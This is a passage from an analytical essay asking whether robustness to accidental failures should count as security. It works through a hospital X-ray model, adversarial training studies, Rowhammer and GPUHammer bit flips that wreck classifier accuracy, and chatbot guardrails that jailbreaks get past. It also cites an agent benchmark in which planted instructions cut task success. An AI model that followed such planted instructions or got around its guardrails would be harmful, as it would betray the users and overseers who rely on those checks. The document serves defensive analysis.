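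They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones. They define effective robustness as

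ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the old photographs and acc₂ its accuracy on the new ones. A positive ρ means that the model does better on the new photographs than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect.

They then compared each model's ρ on ImageNetV2 with its robustness to artificial changes. The correlation was a weak 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. For attacks it was −0.05, so a classifier's robustness to attacks was almost no help in predicting how it would cope with freshly collected photographs.

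Adversarial training did help with some natural changes. One test used neighbouring video frames, which look the same to a person, and scored each classifier on the frame where it did worst. This resembles an attack with a very limited choice of changes. Models with adversarial training had an average ρ of 6.7 percentage points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training had also reduced their ordinary accuracy so much that, among ResNet-50 models, they still got fewer of the worst frames right than models without it, by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second. On a collection of sculptures, paintings and other renditions, one model with adversarial training scored 22.7 points higher than expected and 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

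The only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied image collections, and the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One model trained on 300 million images showed no improvement. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, is unusually robust to natural shifts. Qi, Huang and colleagues later attributed much of this robustness to the training data as well, saying that it came from ordinary average-case training on a web collection large enough to include many of those shifts.

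These results suggest that the ranking model's developer should address the new scanner problem by collecting X-rays from many scanners, and probably shouldn't expect adversarial training to replace that data. All the figures describe classifiers from 2020 or earlier, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how much worse a current model would perform. They are useful for comparing the two kinds of stress, because the same models faced both.

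### Why training against attacks can backfire

The poor transfer may be due to spurious features, details that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. If most of the training images of collapsed lungs came from a portable scanner, the ranking model might learn to recognise the scanner, which would work only until the hospital replaced it.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training can make models rely more heavily on spurious features. The effect depends on how the size of a permitted change is measured, and under some measures it occurs however large or small those features are. A model trained this way can resist tiny edits to each pixel but be more easily misled when the background changes.

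The trade-off doesn't seem to hold in every case, though. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses examples in which a spurious feature matches the right answer in 95% of the training data but is no help in the test data. It finds that adversarial changes can improve robustness to such a shift under specific conditions. An engineer therefore can't assume that adversarial training will help or hurt with the new scanner, and has to test the model on the scanner's images.

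Robustness to attacks isn't a single property either. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 models face several types of attack. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, but it agrees with an earlier benchmark it describes, in which Dai and colleagues ran nine types of attack on 16 models. When the attacker could choose the type, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average had improved. Repairs for one attack often fail on another, and security teams already handle both, so the poor transfer between attacks and accidents can't by itself show that they need separate teams.

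### Which attackers are realistic

Most of the experiments above model a deliberate failure as a tiny change to a randomly chosen image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubted that real attackers work like this. They counted well over fifty papers on defences that used roughly this setup, many of them citing security as the reason. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and couldn't find a convincing one.

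Real attackers usually have more freedom. A spammer creates an image from scratch. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. The most popular example in the research was a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

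One fix can cover both accidental and deliberate failures in the case of the knocked-over sign. Wind also blows signs over, so the car's designers have to make it safe at a junction where the sign is missing, and this also protects it when a vandal knocks the sign down. The subtle markings would need a separate defence, and Gilmer and colleagues see little reason to want one if it made the car worse at reading ordinary signs.

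In the "test set attack", an attacker uses accidental errors directly by submitting unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Every classifier that makes mistakes is vulnerable, and many published defences increased the number of ordinary mistakes. People had done something similar for fun, posting on Twitter the errors of an app that identifies whether a photograph shows a hot dog. On this view, reducing accidental errors is security work, because an attacker can find and use them.

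Researchers attacked the best defended model for MNIST's handwritten digits to show how little a defence against tiny changes may achieve. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit perfectly readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six attempts.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this in a separate passage. He argued that, for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Some attack methods lead to an error almost every time, even though the errors they reach are an extremely small fraction of all possible images. As in the one-in-a-million problem, a classifier could therefore make very few accidental mistakes and still be easy to attack.

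Goodfellow's answer was to estimate how often an attacker will be present. If that share is q, a defence is worth having when

q × (errors it prevents under attack) > (1 − q) × (errors it adds otherwise).

For adversarial logit pairing, the break-even point was 7.1%. To justify using it, an engineer would have to believe that at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the tested method. That may be plausible for a spam filter, but hardly for a hospital's X-rays. The calculation puts accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness to attack on one scale, but it depends on the share of inputs that come from attackers, which nobody is likely to know. It also became less favourable to adversarial logit pairing after researchers bypassed the defence.

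The hospital's altered X-ray also isn't a very realistic attack by the standards of Gilmer and colleagues. Someone who can write to the image store could delete the image or swap two patients' names. A subtle alteration makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants the delay to look accidental when a radiologist reads the image. The hospital would probably do more good by controlling who can write to the store than by retraining the model.

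### Language models

Comparisons of this kind are much rarer for language models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) notes that existing evaluations offer limited evidence on whether different corruptions of a text affect a model in the same way. Its own experiments come close to the comparison needed here. They test six natural and artificial changes, including keyboard typos and shuffled words, and compare random replacements with deliberate ones at the same positions in the text. The deliberate replacements come from HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to find the most harmful substitution. Because the positions are the same, any difference in effect is due to how the replacements were chosen, not how much of the text was changed.

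The paper also looks inside the models, where two changes that alter a model's answer to a similar degree can disrupt different parts. A chatbot that gives the same wrong answer after a typo and after an attack may therefore need a different repair for each.

It is also hard to tell from a typo alone whether it was deliberate. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats attacks and unfamiliar data as separate dimensions of robustness, but notes that researchers have used typos as an attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates typos based on real keyboard layouts, and finds that models respond differently to these than to letters changed without regard to layout. If researchers can't use random letter changes to stand in for real typos, they should be cautious about using an attacker's typos for that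 purpose.

Guardrails are the clearest case of a repair that has worked better against accidents than against attacks. Qi, Huang and colleagues say that training chatbots on human preferences and filtering their inputs and outputs reduces accidental harm, such as unprompted toxic answers. Jailbreaks easily got past the same measures. Qi, Huang and colleagues think people should judge the measures separately on accidents and on attacks, though critics sometimes take the jailbreaks as proof that the measures don't work. Adversarial logit pairing had the same mixed record with images.

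### Agents and overloaded services

Researchers have often measured how agents perform under attack without measuring how they handle accidental faults. Talluri cites AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attempts to plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, completed 69% of the tasks normally and 45% under attack. To compare attacks with accidents, a researcher would also have to run the same tasks with tools that time out, return old data or change their format. The cited results don't include that test.

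Controls outside the model may address both accidental and deliberate failures better than retraining does. Qi, Li and colleagues list controls for each stage of an agent's work, such as filters on its inputs, checks on its plans and limits on its tools. If the appointment-booking agent can't cancel more than one appointment without asking a person, that rule stops a mass cancellation whether the cause is an outdated calendar or a malicious email. A jailbreak filter would catch only the email, since an outdated calendar contains no suspicious instruction.

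Overload is partly the same technical problem whether it is accidental or deliberate. Spare capacity would help the hospital with both a motorway pile-up and a flood of fake images. Once capacity runs out, the hospital can block the fake images, but every image from the pile-up belongs to a patient, so it has to decide who waits.

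## The case for treating it as security

Accidents and attacks often need different fixes, but that doesn't settle whether one team should be responsible for both. People who want non-adversarial robustness to count as security can point to what users lose, what an attacker might later do with a weakness, or the powers security teams already have.

### Responsibility for every cause of loss

The simplest argument ignores causes altogether:

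1. People who use a system need its data to be correct and its service to be available.
2. An accident can take away either of these as completely as an attack can.
3. The security team is responsible for integrity and availability.
4. The security team should therefore deal with everything that threatens them, including accidents.

*A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (Cebula and Young, 2010), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, takes a view of this kind. It defines these risks as ones with "consequences affecting the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of information or information systems" and lists the causes separately. The causes include mistakes by people who know the correct procedure, such as the clerk who deleted the wrong X-rays, and hardware that can't handle its load, as in the patient surge. They also include skipped maintenance,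 which may have ruined the detector, and components that don't work together properly, which fairly describes the ranking model and the new scanner. NIST's guide to engineering secure systems is similarly broad.

One objection is that almost every software bug would become a security matter. If a rounding error adds a penny to a patient's bill, the bill is incorrect data, and on a wide view of integrity the security team would have to deal with it. Cebula and Young also list lawsuits, failed suppliers and economic conditions among their causes. Their four main classes of cause draw on the banking industry's definition of operational risk, so banks already called the whole group "operational risk" rather than "security".

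A defender of the argument can set a limit, as NIST allows, so that the hospital ignores the penny but includes the delayed X-ray. The biased model would then count too, because it also delays treatment. Defining integrity narrowly would exclude most ordinary bugs, but also the new scanner. The argument is therefore much stronger for overload than for distribution shift.

The third premise is also doubtful. Google's reliability engineers are responsible for availability too. If being responsible for availability made a team responsible for everything that disrupts it, those engineers would have as strong a claim to denial-of-service attacks as the security team would have to motorway pile-ups.

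### Rowhammer

Another argument is about what can happen after engineers discover a weakness:

1. An accidental failure can expose a weakness that remains in the system.
2. Someone who learns of the weakness may be able to trigger it on purpose.
3. Engineers often can't tell in advance which weaknesses an attacker could use.
4. They should therefore treat accidental failures as security problems from the start.

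The best-known example is Rowhammer, a fault in computer memory. DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. As manufacturers made the cells smaller and packed them closer together, reading one row many times in quick succession began to disturb the rows beside it. Bits in those rows could change from 1 to 0, or from 0 to 1, even though no program had written to them.

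In *Retrospective* (2023), Mutlu recalls that people in the industry knew of the RowHammer problem by 2012 but that nobody had analysed it comprehensively. His research group came to it while studying how memory fails as it shrinks, which is reliability work. One conference rejected the group's paper in 2013, and it appeared the next year as *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014). According to a later summary, *RowHammer* (2016), the group found the errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules it tested, including every module from 2012 and 2013. The group also showed that an ordinary, unprivileged program could cause the errors, and suggested that an attacker could exploit this.

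In March 2015, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) described two working attacks in a blog post for Project Zero, a security research team at Google. One escaped from a sandbox, which is software that confines untrusted programs. The other let an ordinary program on a Linux computer read and change everything in memory. They found the errors in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, but they warned that the sample wasn't representative.

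Seaborn and Dullien thought manufacturers might have considered Rowhammer only a reliability problem. Manufacturers evidently knew about the fault, because a recent memory standard already contained protections against it. But of the public material Seaborn and Dullien had seen, only the 2014 paper discussed security. They concluded that problems people regard as "only" reliability issues "often have significant security implications".

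Another of their tests shows why it matters whether engineers think they are preventing chance errors or attacks. On one laptop, they could cause an error in less than five minutes. After they installed the manufacturer's latest update, which probably made the computer refresh its memory more often, it took almost 40 minutes. That would be a real improvement if the errors arose by chance, but an attacker only has to wait about 35 minutes longer.

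Rowhammer supports the second and third premises better than the first. Researchers studied the weakness by testing chips in a laboratory rather than by investigating an accident. Seaborn and Dullien mention reports, which they couldn't verify, that ordinary software could trigger the errors. They also found that the necessary pattern of memory use seems to be rare on normal computers, so a company that relied on accidents to reveal Rowhammer might not have discovered it for a long time.

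The researchers who described the fault saw it as both a reliability problem and a security problem from the beginning, though the manufacturers may have missed the security problem. Mutlu uses "robustness" to cover safety, security and reliability together.

### Graphics cards and model accuracy

Most large AI models run on graphics cards, which have their own type of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused Rowhammer errors in that memory for the first time. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000, a card common in workstations and available from cloud companies. They used four of the flips to corrupt five image classifiers by changing one weight in each, a number the model learned in training.

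Two of the four flips cut the models' average accuracy on ImageNet's photographs from about 71% to about 0.1%. The most accurate model, ResNet50, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and 0.02% with the other. Neither of the remaining two flips lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

The result depended on which bit changed. These models store each weight in 16 bits as an exponent and a string of digits, as in scientific notation. Changing one of the digits alters the weight only slightly, but changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the others.

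The figures come from the most damaging of 50 attempts on each model, although eight were usually enough when the attacker used one of the harmful flips. The graphics card's error correction was off, and the same tests flipped no bits on two other NVIDIA cards. The attacker also had to share the card with the victim, so a hospital that runs its ranking model on its own computer is less exposed to this attack than one that rents time on a shared card.

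Error correction adds extra bits to each small block of data so the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, have since shown that it isn't enough. With error correction off, they flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With error correction on, they caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. They also showed that a program could still give itself privileges it shouldn't have.

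This type of error correction works well when flipped bits are rare and scattered, because two or three seldom land in the same block. But an attacker who can flip thousands of bits will eventually get several in one block. An engineer who thought of memory errors only as accidents could reasonably have turned on error correction and considered the problem solved.

### How many accidental failures help an attacker

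Rowhammer may be famous because it is unusual. If most accidental failures are useless to an attacker, security engineers who examined all of them would waste most of their time.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2021) give one estimate of the proportion in *SyzScope*. They studied 1,170 bugs that looked low-risk in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An automated service had found the bugs by sending the kernel large numbers of unusual requests. They searched for worse consequences, such as letting a program write to memory it shouldn't be able to change, and 183 of the bugs, or about 16%, had at least one. The share an attacker could exploit may be lower, since they don't claim that all 183 are exploitable, or higher, since their search could miss dangerous consequences.

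Of the 287 bugs that first appeared as improper reads of memory, 137 (48%) turned out to be high-risk. Of the other 883, which first appeared as warnings, crashes and similar errors, only 46 (5%) did. An engineer with little time could therefore start with the improper reads.

The share of bit flips that are useful to an attacker can be even smaller. Seaborn and Dullien's sandbox attack could use 13% of the possible flips in the code it targeted, though they thought more work would raise that figure. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied single flips in the image classifier VGG16, counting a flip as harmful if the model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy. They estimated that an attacker who could choose which of a weight's 32 bits to flip would succeed about 42.1% of the time, even without knowing which weight it was. For a flip at a random position, they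 cautiously assumed that only one bit in each weight matters, divided by 32, and got 1.32%.

A small percentage is little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each random flip has a 1.32% chance of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 flips does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0132)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Hong and colleagues also simulated attackers who could not control where in the victim's memory the bit flips landed. Across 12 types of memory, these attackers badly damaged the model in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs.

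The stronger reply to the objection is that recognising an exploitable bug too late can seriously harm people. Zou and colleagues describe a Linux bug that the same automated service reported and developers fixed within 52 days. The fix took more than a year to reach Android phones because nobody had realised the bug was a security problem. Google recognised how serious it was only after attackers had started using it.

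All these proportions are about memory and operating systems, where one bug can give an attacker control of a whole computer. A hospital can't use them to estimate what share of a model's ordinary mistakes would help an attacker, but it can judge each case. The clerk's accident shows that one account can erase forty patients' X-rays, so someone with a stolen password might be able to do the same deliberately. The surge shows roughly how many images it takes to stall the ranking model. The new scanner shows that a change in contrast lowers the scores, but anyone who could change the contrast of stored images could probably delete them too. An attacker would gain very little from the biased model.

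A security engineer should therefore see reports of accidental failures, and would have good reason to keep some and pass the rest to other teams. This is a weaker claim than the argument's conclusion that all accidental failures are security problems. It also doesn't require a broad definition of security, because the intent test already covers weaknesses like Rowhammer.

### The powers of a security team

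The last argument is about getting the work done:

1. Security teams often have a mandate from senior management, staff on call day and night, and the power to stop a release.
2. People who work on non-adversarial robustness often lack these.
3. If an organisation treated robustness as security, the security team could use its powers on robustness problems.
4. Organisations should therefore treat robustness as security.

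The first two premises need evidence because they are claims about how organisations work. The survey of the English health service suggests that safety work can be severely understaffed, but it doesn't show that security teams in the same organisations had more staff or more authority. Google is a counterexample to the second premise, at least for reliability, because its reliability engineers are on call and their error budget gives them grounds to slow down releases.

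Some evidence supports the third premise, that people act faster on problems they see as dangerous. In the records that Zou and colleagues examined, bugs that let a program write beyond its allotted memory were fixed after an average of 29 days, compared with 89 days for bugs that only let it read there. Fixes for the write bugs also reached one version of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, after an average of 59 days, compared with 83 days for bugs that had appeared only as warnings. The bugs may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were to repair, so how dangerous they seemed may not explain the whole difference.

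Security teams also have established ways to change machines that customers already own. Mutlu recalls that after the 2014 paper on Rowhammer, Apple announced more frequent memory refreshes in a security update. But Seaborn and Dullien tested an ordinary update from another manufacturer, and it seems to have made the same change, so companies can evidently deliver such a repair without calling it security.

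Tallam (2025) argues in *Security-First AI* that organisations should put security before other work on trustworthy AI. They would first secure the data, the models and the systems around them, then add safety measures, and then continually test and improve both. Tallam's reason is that nobody can rely on a safety measure if an attacker can change the data, models or systems it depends on. This is sensible as far as it goes, since the hospital's tests of the ranking model would mean little if someone had tampered with the test images.

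But Tallam's proposal defines AI security as protection from "adversarial manipulation and unauthorized access", and leaves the prevention of inadvertent harm to safety. If the hospital followed the phases strictly, it would lock down its image store before it tested the model on the new scanner, even though the scanner is already delaying treatment. Some of the recommended tools would still help. Tallam suggests monitoring for anomalies, which can reveal a model's gradual drift as well as poisoned data, and might well flag the new scanner's images. The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and its author works at a security company as well as at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper gives no figures on budgets, staffing or authority, so it can't support the first two premises.

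Even if both premises are true, an organisation can give the authority to the people who lack it. Suppose the hospital's medical physicists notice that the model is misjudging images from the new scanner but aren't allowed to switch the model off. The hospital can allow them to. If it treats the scanner as a security problem instead, security engineers keep that power, and they may not know what a normal chest X-ray looks like.

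The best reply is that setting up new authority takes time and money. A small hospital may have only one technical team on duty at night and be unable to pay for another. If that is the security team, using it would be much better than leaving a faulty model running until morning. But the hospital can do that with a written rule that the security engineer on duty at night may switch off the model, whatever the cause, and must then call a medical physicist. The rule works just as well if everyone still regards the new scanner as a reliability problem.

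## The case for leaving it to reliability and safety teams

People who would leave non-adversarial robustness to reliability and safety teams assume that those teams and security teams know different things. The same assumption underlies a rule that lets a security engineer switch off the ranking model at night but then requires the engineer to call a medical physicist. Supporters of this view argue that accidents need different tools and evidence, that a team worried about attackers may neglect accidents, and that protecting against accidents sometimes conflicts with protecting against attacks. They can also cite older industries that separate safety from security.

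### Checksums and keys

The argument from tools has four steps:

1. Engineers use different tools against accidents and attacks.
2. A tool that works well against one may do little about the other.
3. Engineers do better work with tools they know.
4. Accidents should therefore go to engineers who know the tools for accidents.

Lin, Sun and Shroff's story of Alice and Bob illustrates the first two premises. With a 32-bit checksum, a message thoroughly garbled by noise has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. Eve, an attacker, can recompute the checksum, so her altered message always passes unless Alice uses a keyed authentication code instead.

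Lin, Sun and Shroff list separate tools for AI systems too. They suggest operational constraints and confidence thresholds for natural distribution shift, and adversarial training and cleaning up inputs for attacks. With a confidence threshold, the hospital would send an X-ray straight to a radiologist whenever the model's confidence in its score was too low. That could catch many images from the new scanner, provided the model's confidence is lower on them. But an attacker could look for an alteration that makes the model give a wrong score with high confidence.

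But a keyed code also catches noise. If one bit changes by accident, the code no longer matches and Bob rejects the message, so Alice could drop the checksum and use the keyed code for both jobs. She and Bob would then have to look after a secret key. If Bob lost it, he couldn't verify any message, even an undamaged one. Even with the key, he couldn't use the code to repair a damaged message, as he could with an error-correcting code.

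The new scanner is a better example for the argument than noise. Its images would pass both checks, because each arrives exactly as the scanner produced it. To fix the problem, someone has to collect X-rays from more scanners and retrain or adjust the model, and knowing cryptography doesn't help with that.

The argument is therefore fairly strong for distribution shift but weaker for overload, because spare capacity helps against both accidents and attacks. The argument also rests on differences in skills, but one team can have both sets. Lin, Sun and Shroff separate safety from security by intent, yet they recommend teams that include AI developers, safety engineers and cybersecurity experts.

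### How many X-rays a test needs

Another argument concerns evidence:

1. Engineers can often estimate from data how frequently an accident will happen.
2. They can't estimate an attacker's next choice in this way, because the attacker may react to the defence.
3. Reliability engineers already work with failure rates, while security engineers mostly look for weaknesses.
4. Accidents should therefore go to reliability engineers.

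Suppose the medical physicists test the model on 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs from the new scanner, and it ranks every one correctly. If the model's true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 1%, so the physicists can be reasonably confident that the model misses no more than one in a hundred. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

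The calculation assumes that later images will resemble the tested ones. This is reasonable for images from the same scanner and similar patients, but not for images altered by an attacker, who can choose a kind that the physicists didn't test.

But data is often missing when people need it most. A scanner has no record at the hospital on the day it arrives, and collecting 300 cases of collapsed lung could take a long time. The physicists would need about three million tests without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in a million images. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, similarly argue that autonomous systems such as driverless trains operate in such varied conditions that a conservative test would need an impractically large number of samples.

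Still, the physicists can pool their results with those of other hospitals that own the scanner, and the scanner won't change its behaviour because they tested it. A year without failures is good evidence about a scanner but poor evidence about an attacker, who may have spent the year waiting. The difference is smaller for crude attacks, because a security team can count and predict the fraudulent emails that arrive every week. The second premise is most convincing when a skilled attacker has picked this hospital.

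### Cheap measures that an attacker can bypass

A team's attention is limited, which leads to a third argument:

1. Every team has to discard some useful measures for lack of time or money.
2. A team that worries about strong attackers will tend to discard measures that such attackers can bypass.
3. Some of those measures prevent many accidents cheaply.
4. Someone who is mainly concerned with accidents should therefore decide whether to keep them.

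Qi, Huang and colleagues supply the second and third premises, citing the experiment in which a defence that failed against attacks still helped a model handle noise and blur. The hospital might face a similar choice. A program could warn the radiologists whenever an X-ray's average brightness was unusual. It would cost very little and catch many images from a badly adjusted scanner, but an attacker could easily keep the brightness normal. A security engineer might reasonably say that the warning wouldn't stop an attacker, and spend the money on securing the image store instead.

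There is little evidence for this bias. Qi, Huang and colleagues cite an experiment on image classifiers but no organisation that discarded a useful measure. Competent security teams also use many imperfect measures, including spam filters. The opposite bias is also possible, because a team focused on accidents may overlook what a determined attacker could do.

A defender of the argument can reply that separate budgets protect whichever work is neglected. American research funders have separated theirs. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme includes robustness and reliability under uncertainty, but excludes research on securing such systems against adversaries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, has supported defences against attacks through its own programme. A researcher who studies noisy sensors can apply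 to the first programme without competing against someone who studies attacks. This is evidence that funders can separate the two kinds of work, but not that doing so has led to better research.

### Doors that fail open

The last of the four arguments is about conflicting goals:

1. Some designs that protect people in an accident help an attacker, and some that stop an attacker make an accident worse.
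2. A team will tend to settle such conflicts in favour of its own goal.
3. If the security team settles them alone, protection against accidents will often lose.
4. Protection against accidents should therefore have a team of its own.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, is the source of the example of the electronic door lock that opens in a power cut. In the book's terms, quoted in a set of reading notes titled *Reliability security and AI risk notes from infosec textbook*, that lock "fails safe", or open, while one that stays shut "fails secure" and may trap people inside during a fire.

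Software has to make the same choice. Suppose the hospital's X-ray viewer asks a login server whether each person may open an image, and the server stops responding. If the viewer fails open, the radiologist can treat the patient with the collapsed lung, but anyone else at a hospital computer can look through the patients' images. If it fails secure, the images stay private and the radiologist can't see them either. (Cloudflare's login service failed secure during the 2025 outage.)

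Security measures can also slow down the repair of an accident, as the locked safe did when Google's password manager crashed.

The Linux Documentation Project's *Fail Safe* tells programmers that security-critical programs should refuse malformed requests rather than try to work out what the user wanted. It acknowledges that this can make a program less reliable. If the new scanner labels its files in a slightly unusual way, a program that follows the rule will reject every image, although a more forgiving one could have interpreted the labels. *Fail Safe* also uses "fail safe" to mean refusing service, which the Google engineers call failing secure. Because of this difference, two engineers could agree that the viewer should fail safe and then build viewers that respond to errors in opposite ways.

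This might seem a good reason to have one team, since somebody has to decide whether the door opens, and two teams that never met could easily give it both a fire release and a bolt that keeps it shut. Google's *Preface* to the same book asks whether a system can be secure if it is unreliable, or reliable if it isn't secure, and recommends making both security and reliability central to a system's design.

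But a single team can make the choice without anyone outside the team noticing. If two teams disagree, they have to go to a manager, who can decide case by case. An emergency exit should probably open in a power cut, while a morphine cupboard should probably stay shut. The hospital could also compromise on the X-ray viewer by letting staff in during an outage and recording who opened what. This argument supports having someone represent each goal, though both people could work in the same department.

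### Nuclear power and aviation

Qi, Huang and colleagues look to established industries for guidance. They note that NIST, in its framework, advises people working on AI safety to learn from transport and healthcare.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear safety standards, separates safety from security by intent. Nuclear security concerns criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, such as stealing radioactive material. IAEA training slides list earthquakes, tornadoes, broken pipes and operators' mistakes under safety. An earthquake comes from outside the plant, so the simple version of the direction test would count it as a security problem, but the nuclear industry treats it as a safety problem. By the same reasoning, the hospital's new scanner would be a safety problem.

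The agency does, however, handle both fields in one department, the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security. Lydie Evrard, speaking as its head, explained that both aim to protect people and the environment from radiation. A reactor's containment building serves both fields, since it holds in radioactive material after an accident and is hard for an attacker to break into. In other cases the fields conflict, since a barrier that delays an intruder may also delay a firefighter.

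Managing these effects takes continuing work. According to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*, Juan Carlos Lentijo, then a deputy director general of the agency, called for coordination so that action in one field doesn't harm the other. The agency's reports on the subject include *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) and *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*, which draws on countries' experience. Clements and StJohn-Green warn in *Safety Versus Security* that the industry's "Safety-First" culture can obscure the difference between safety and security at a time when programmable control systems give criminals new opportunities. The nuclear precedent is good support for classifying problems by intent but little support for separate departments.

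Aviation is a better precedent for separate staff. Qi, Huang and colleagues describe safety work there as enforcing standards and operating procedures, and security work as screening passengers and cargo, strengthening cockpit doors and putting police on aircraft. An engine inspector and a baggage screener need very different training. The hospital's two image problems may not need such different training, because anyone working on the new scanner or on altered X-rays has to understand how the model processes images. Aviation also has the door problem, because a cockpit door strong enough to stop a hijacker may stop the crew from reaching a pilot who has collapsed.

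### Three standards for one car

Carmakers have separate international standards for faults, functional limits and attacks. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a malfunctioning brake controller. ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short although nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't pick out a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. If hospitals had the same three standards, the failing detector would come under faults, the new scanner under functional limits, and the altered X-ray under attacks.

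The closest precedent for distribution shift is ISO 21448, a safety standard that Schnitzer and colleagues describe as an extension of ISO 26262. It also shows that "accident" may be too broad a category, because finding a worn-out part takes different methods from finding a situation the designers didn't foresee.

Schnitzer and colleagues' method for the driverless train illustrates how safety engineers can handle robustness. It begins with a list of known problems with AI systems, including lack of robustness. Overall robustness is too broad to measure, so the method breaks it down into particular conditions. For example, an outdoor train has to cope with fog and heavy rain, but a vehicle inside a factory usually doesn't.

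The engineers then write pass-or-fail requirements. For example, one of the train's models marks which pixels of a camera image show the railway track. The engineers can score it by dividing the number of pixels it marks correctly by the number that it marks, that show track, or both. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900, 800 of them correctly, the score is 800 / 1,100, or about 0.73. A requirement might be that the average score in heavy rain stays above 0.7. If the model fails, the engineers improve it and measure again.

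A good score for one model doesn't guarantee a safe train, so Schnitzer and colleagues want safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts to judge together whether the evidence is enough. The hospital could use the same procedure for its new scanner, with a minimum AUROC for each scanner model. The procedure doesn't require an attacker, but a security team could also use it, and a carmaker has to consider all three standards however it divides its staff. The road precedent therefore supports giving distribution shift its own heading under safety, but it doesn't establish which team should do the work.

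### Medical devices

American rules for medical devices suggest that a subject can be neglected when a framework covers it only by implication. Manufacturers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, but Qi, Huang and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers explicitly considered cybersecurity. In 2022, Congress passed legislation requiring them to do so. The researchers conclude that these measures were necessary because the earlier risk assessments had left security out.

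An infusion pump that gives a fatal dose is dangerous whether a bug or an intruder changed the setting, so a careful reader of the safety rules might have considered both causes. But the eight years between the guidance and the law suggest that people shouldn't rely on readers to do so.

This precedent gives only indirect support to leaving accidents to safety teams, because it involves a safety framework neglecting attackers, not a security framework neglecting accidents. If the reverse can also happen, a hospital that moved the new scanner into its security programme without naming it in the rules might find that nobody tested it. The most direct lesson is to name both attackers and accidents in the rules, which the hospital can do whoever is in charge of them.

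### One analysis for accidents and attacks

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the separation that these precedents share. In her view, safety engineers and security engineers are both trying to prevent losses and should start from the same analysis of the system. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) shifts the analysis from the threat that sets off a loss to the system structure that allowed it. An organisation can change its own structure, but it has little control over who might attack it and often can't find out what they intended.

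Their method is called STPA-Sec. The analysts first list the losses they can't accept, such as a patient dying because treatment came too late. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask whether it would lead to harm if it were given when it shouldn't be, not given when it should be, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or continued too long. They look for ways this could happen only in the last step, where the security analysis adds deliberate actions.

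In the hospital, the important command is the one that moves an urgent X-ray to the top of the list. Harm follows if it doesn't come or comes late. The new scanner, the failing detector and the altered image can each prevent it, and the patient surge can delay it. The analysts might decide that a radiologist should glance at every new chest X-ray within 15 minutes, whatever its score. That would protect the patient in the first three cases, and they could choose it before anyone asked about attackers. (It might fail in the surge, when the radiologists are also busy.)

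*SAFE and Secure* describes another joint method, which separates the immediate effect of an error on a component from its cause. An analyst can record that a score arrives late and work out the consequences before considering whether ordinary overload or a flood of fake images delayed it.

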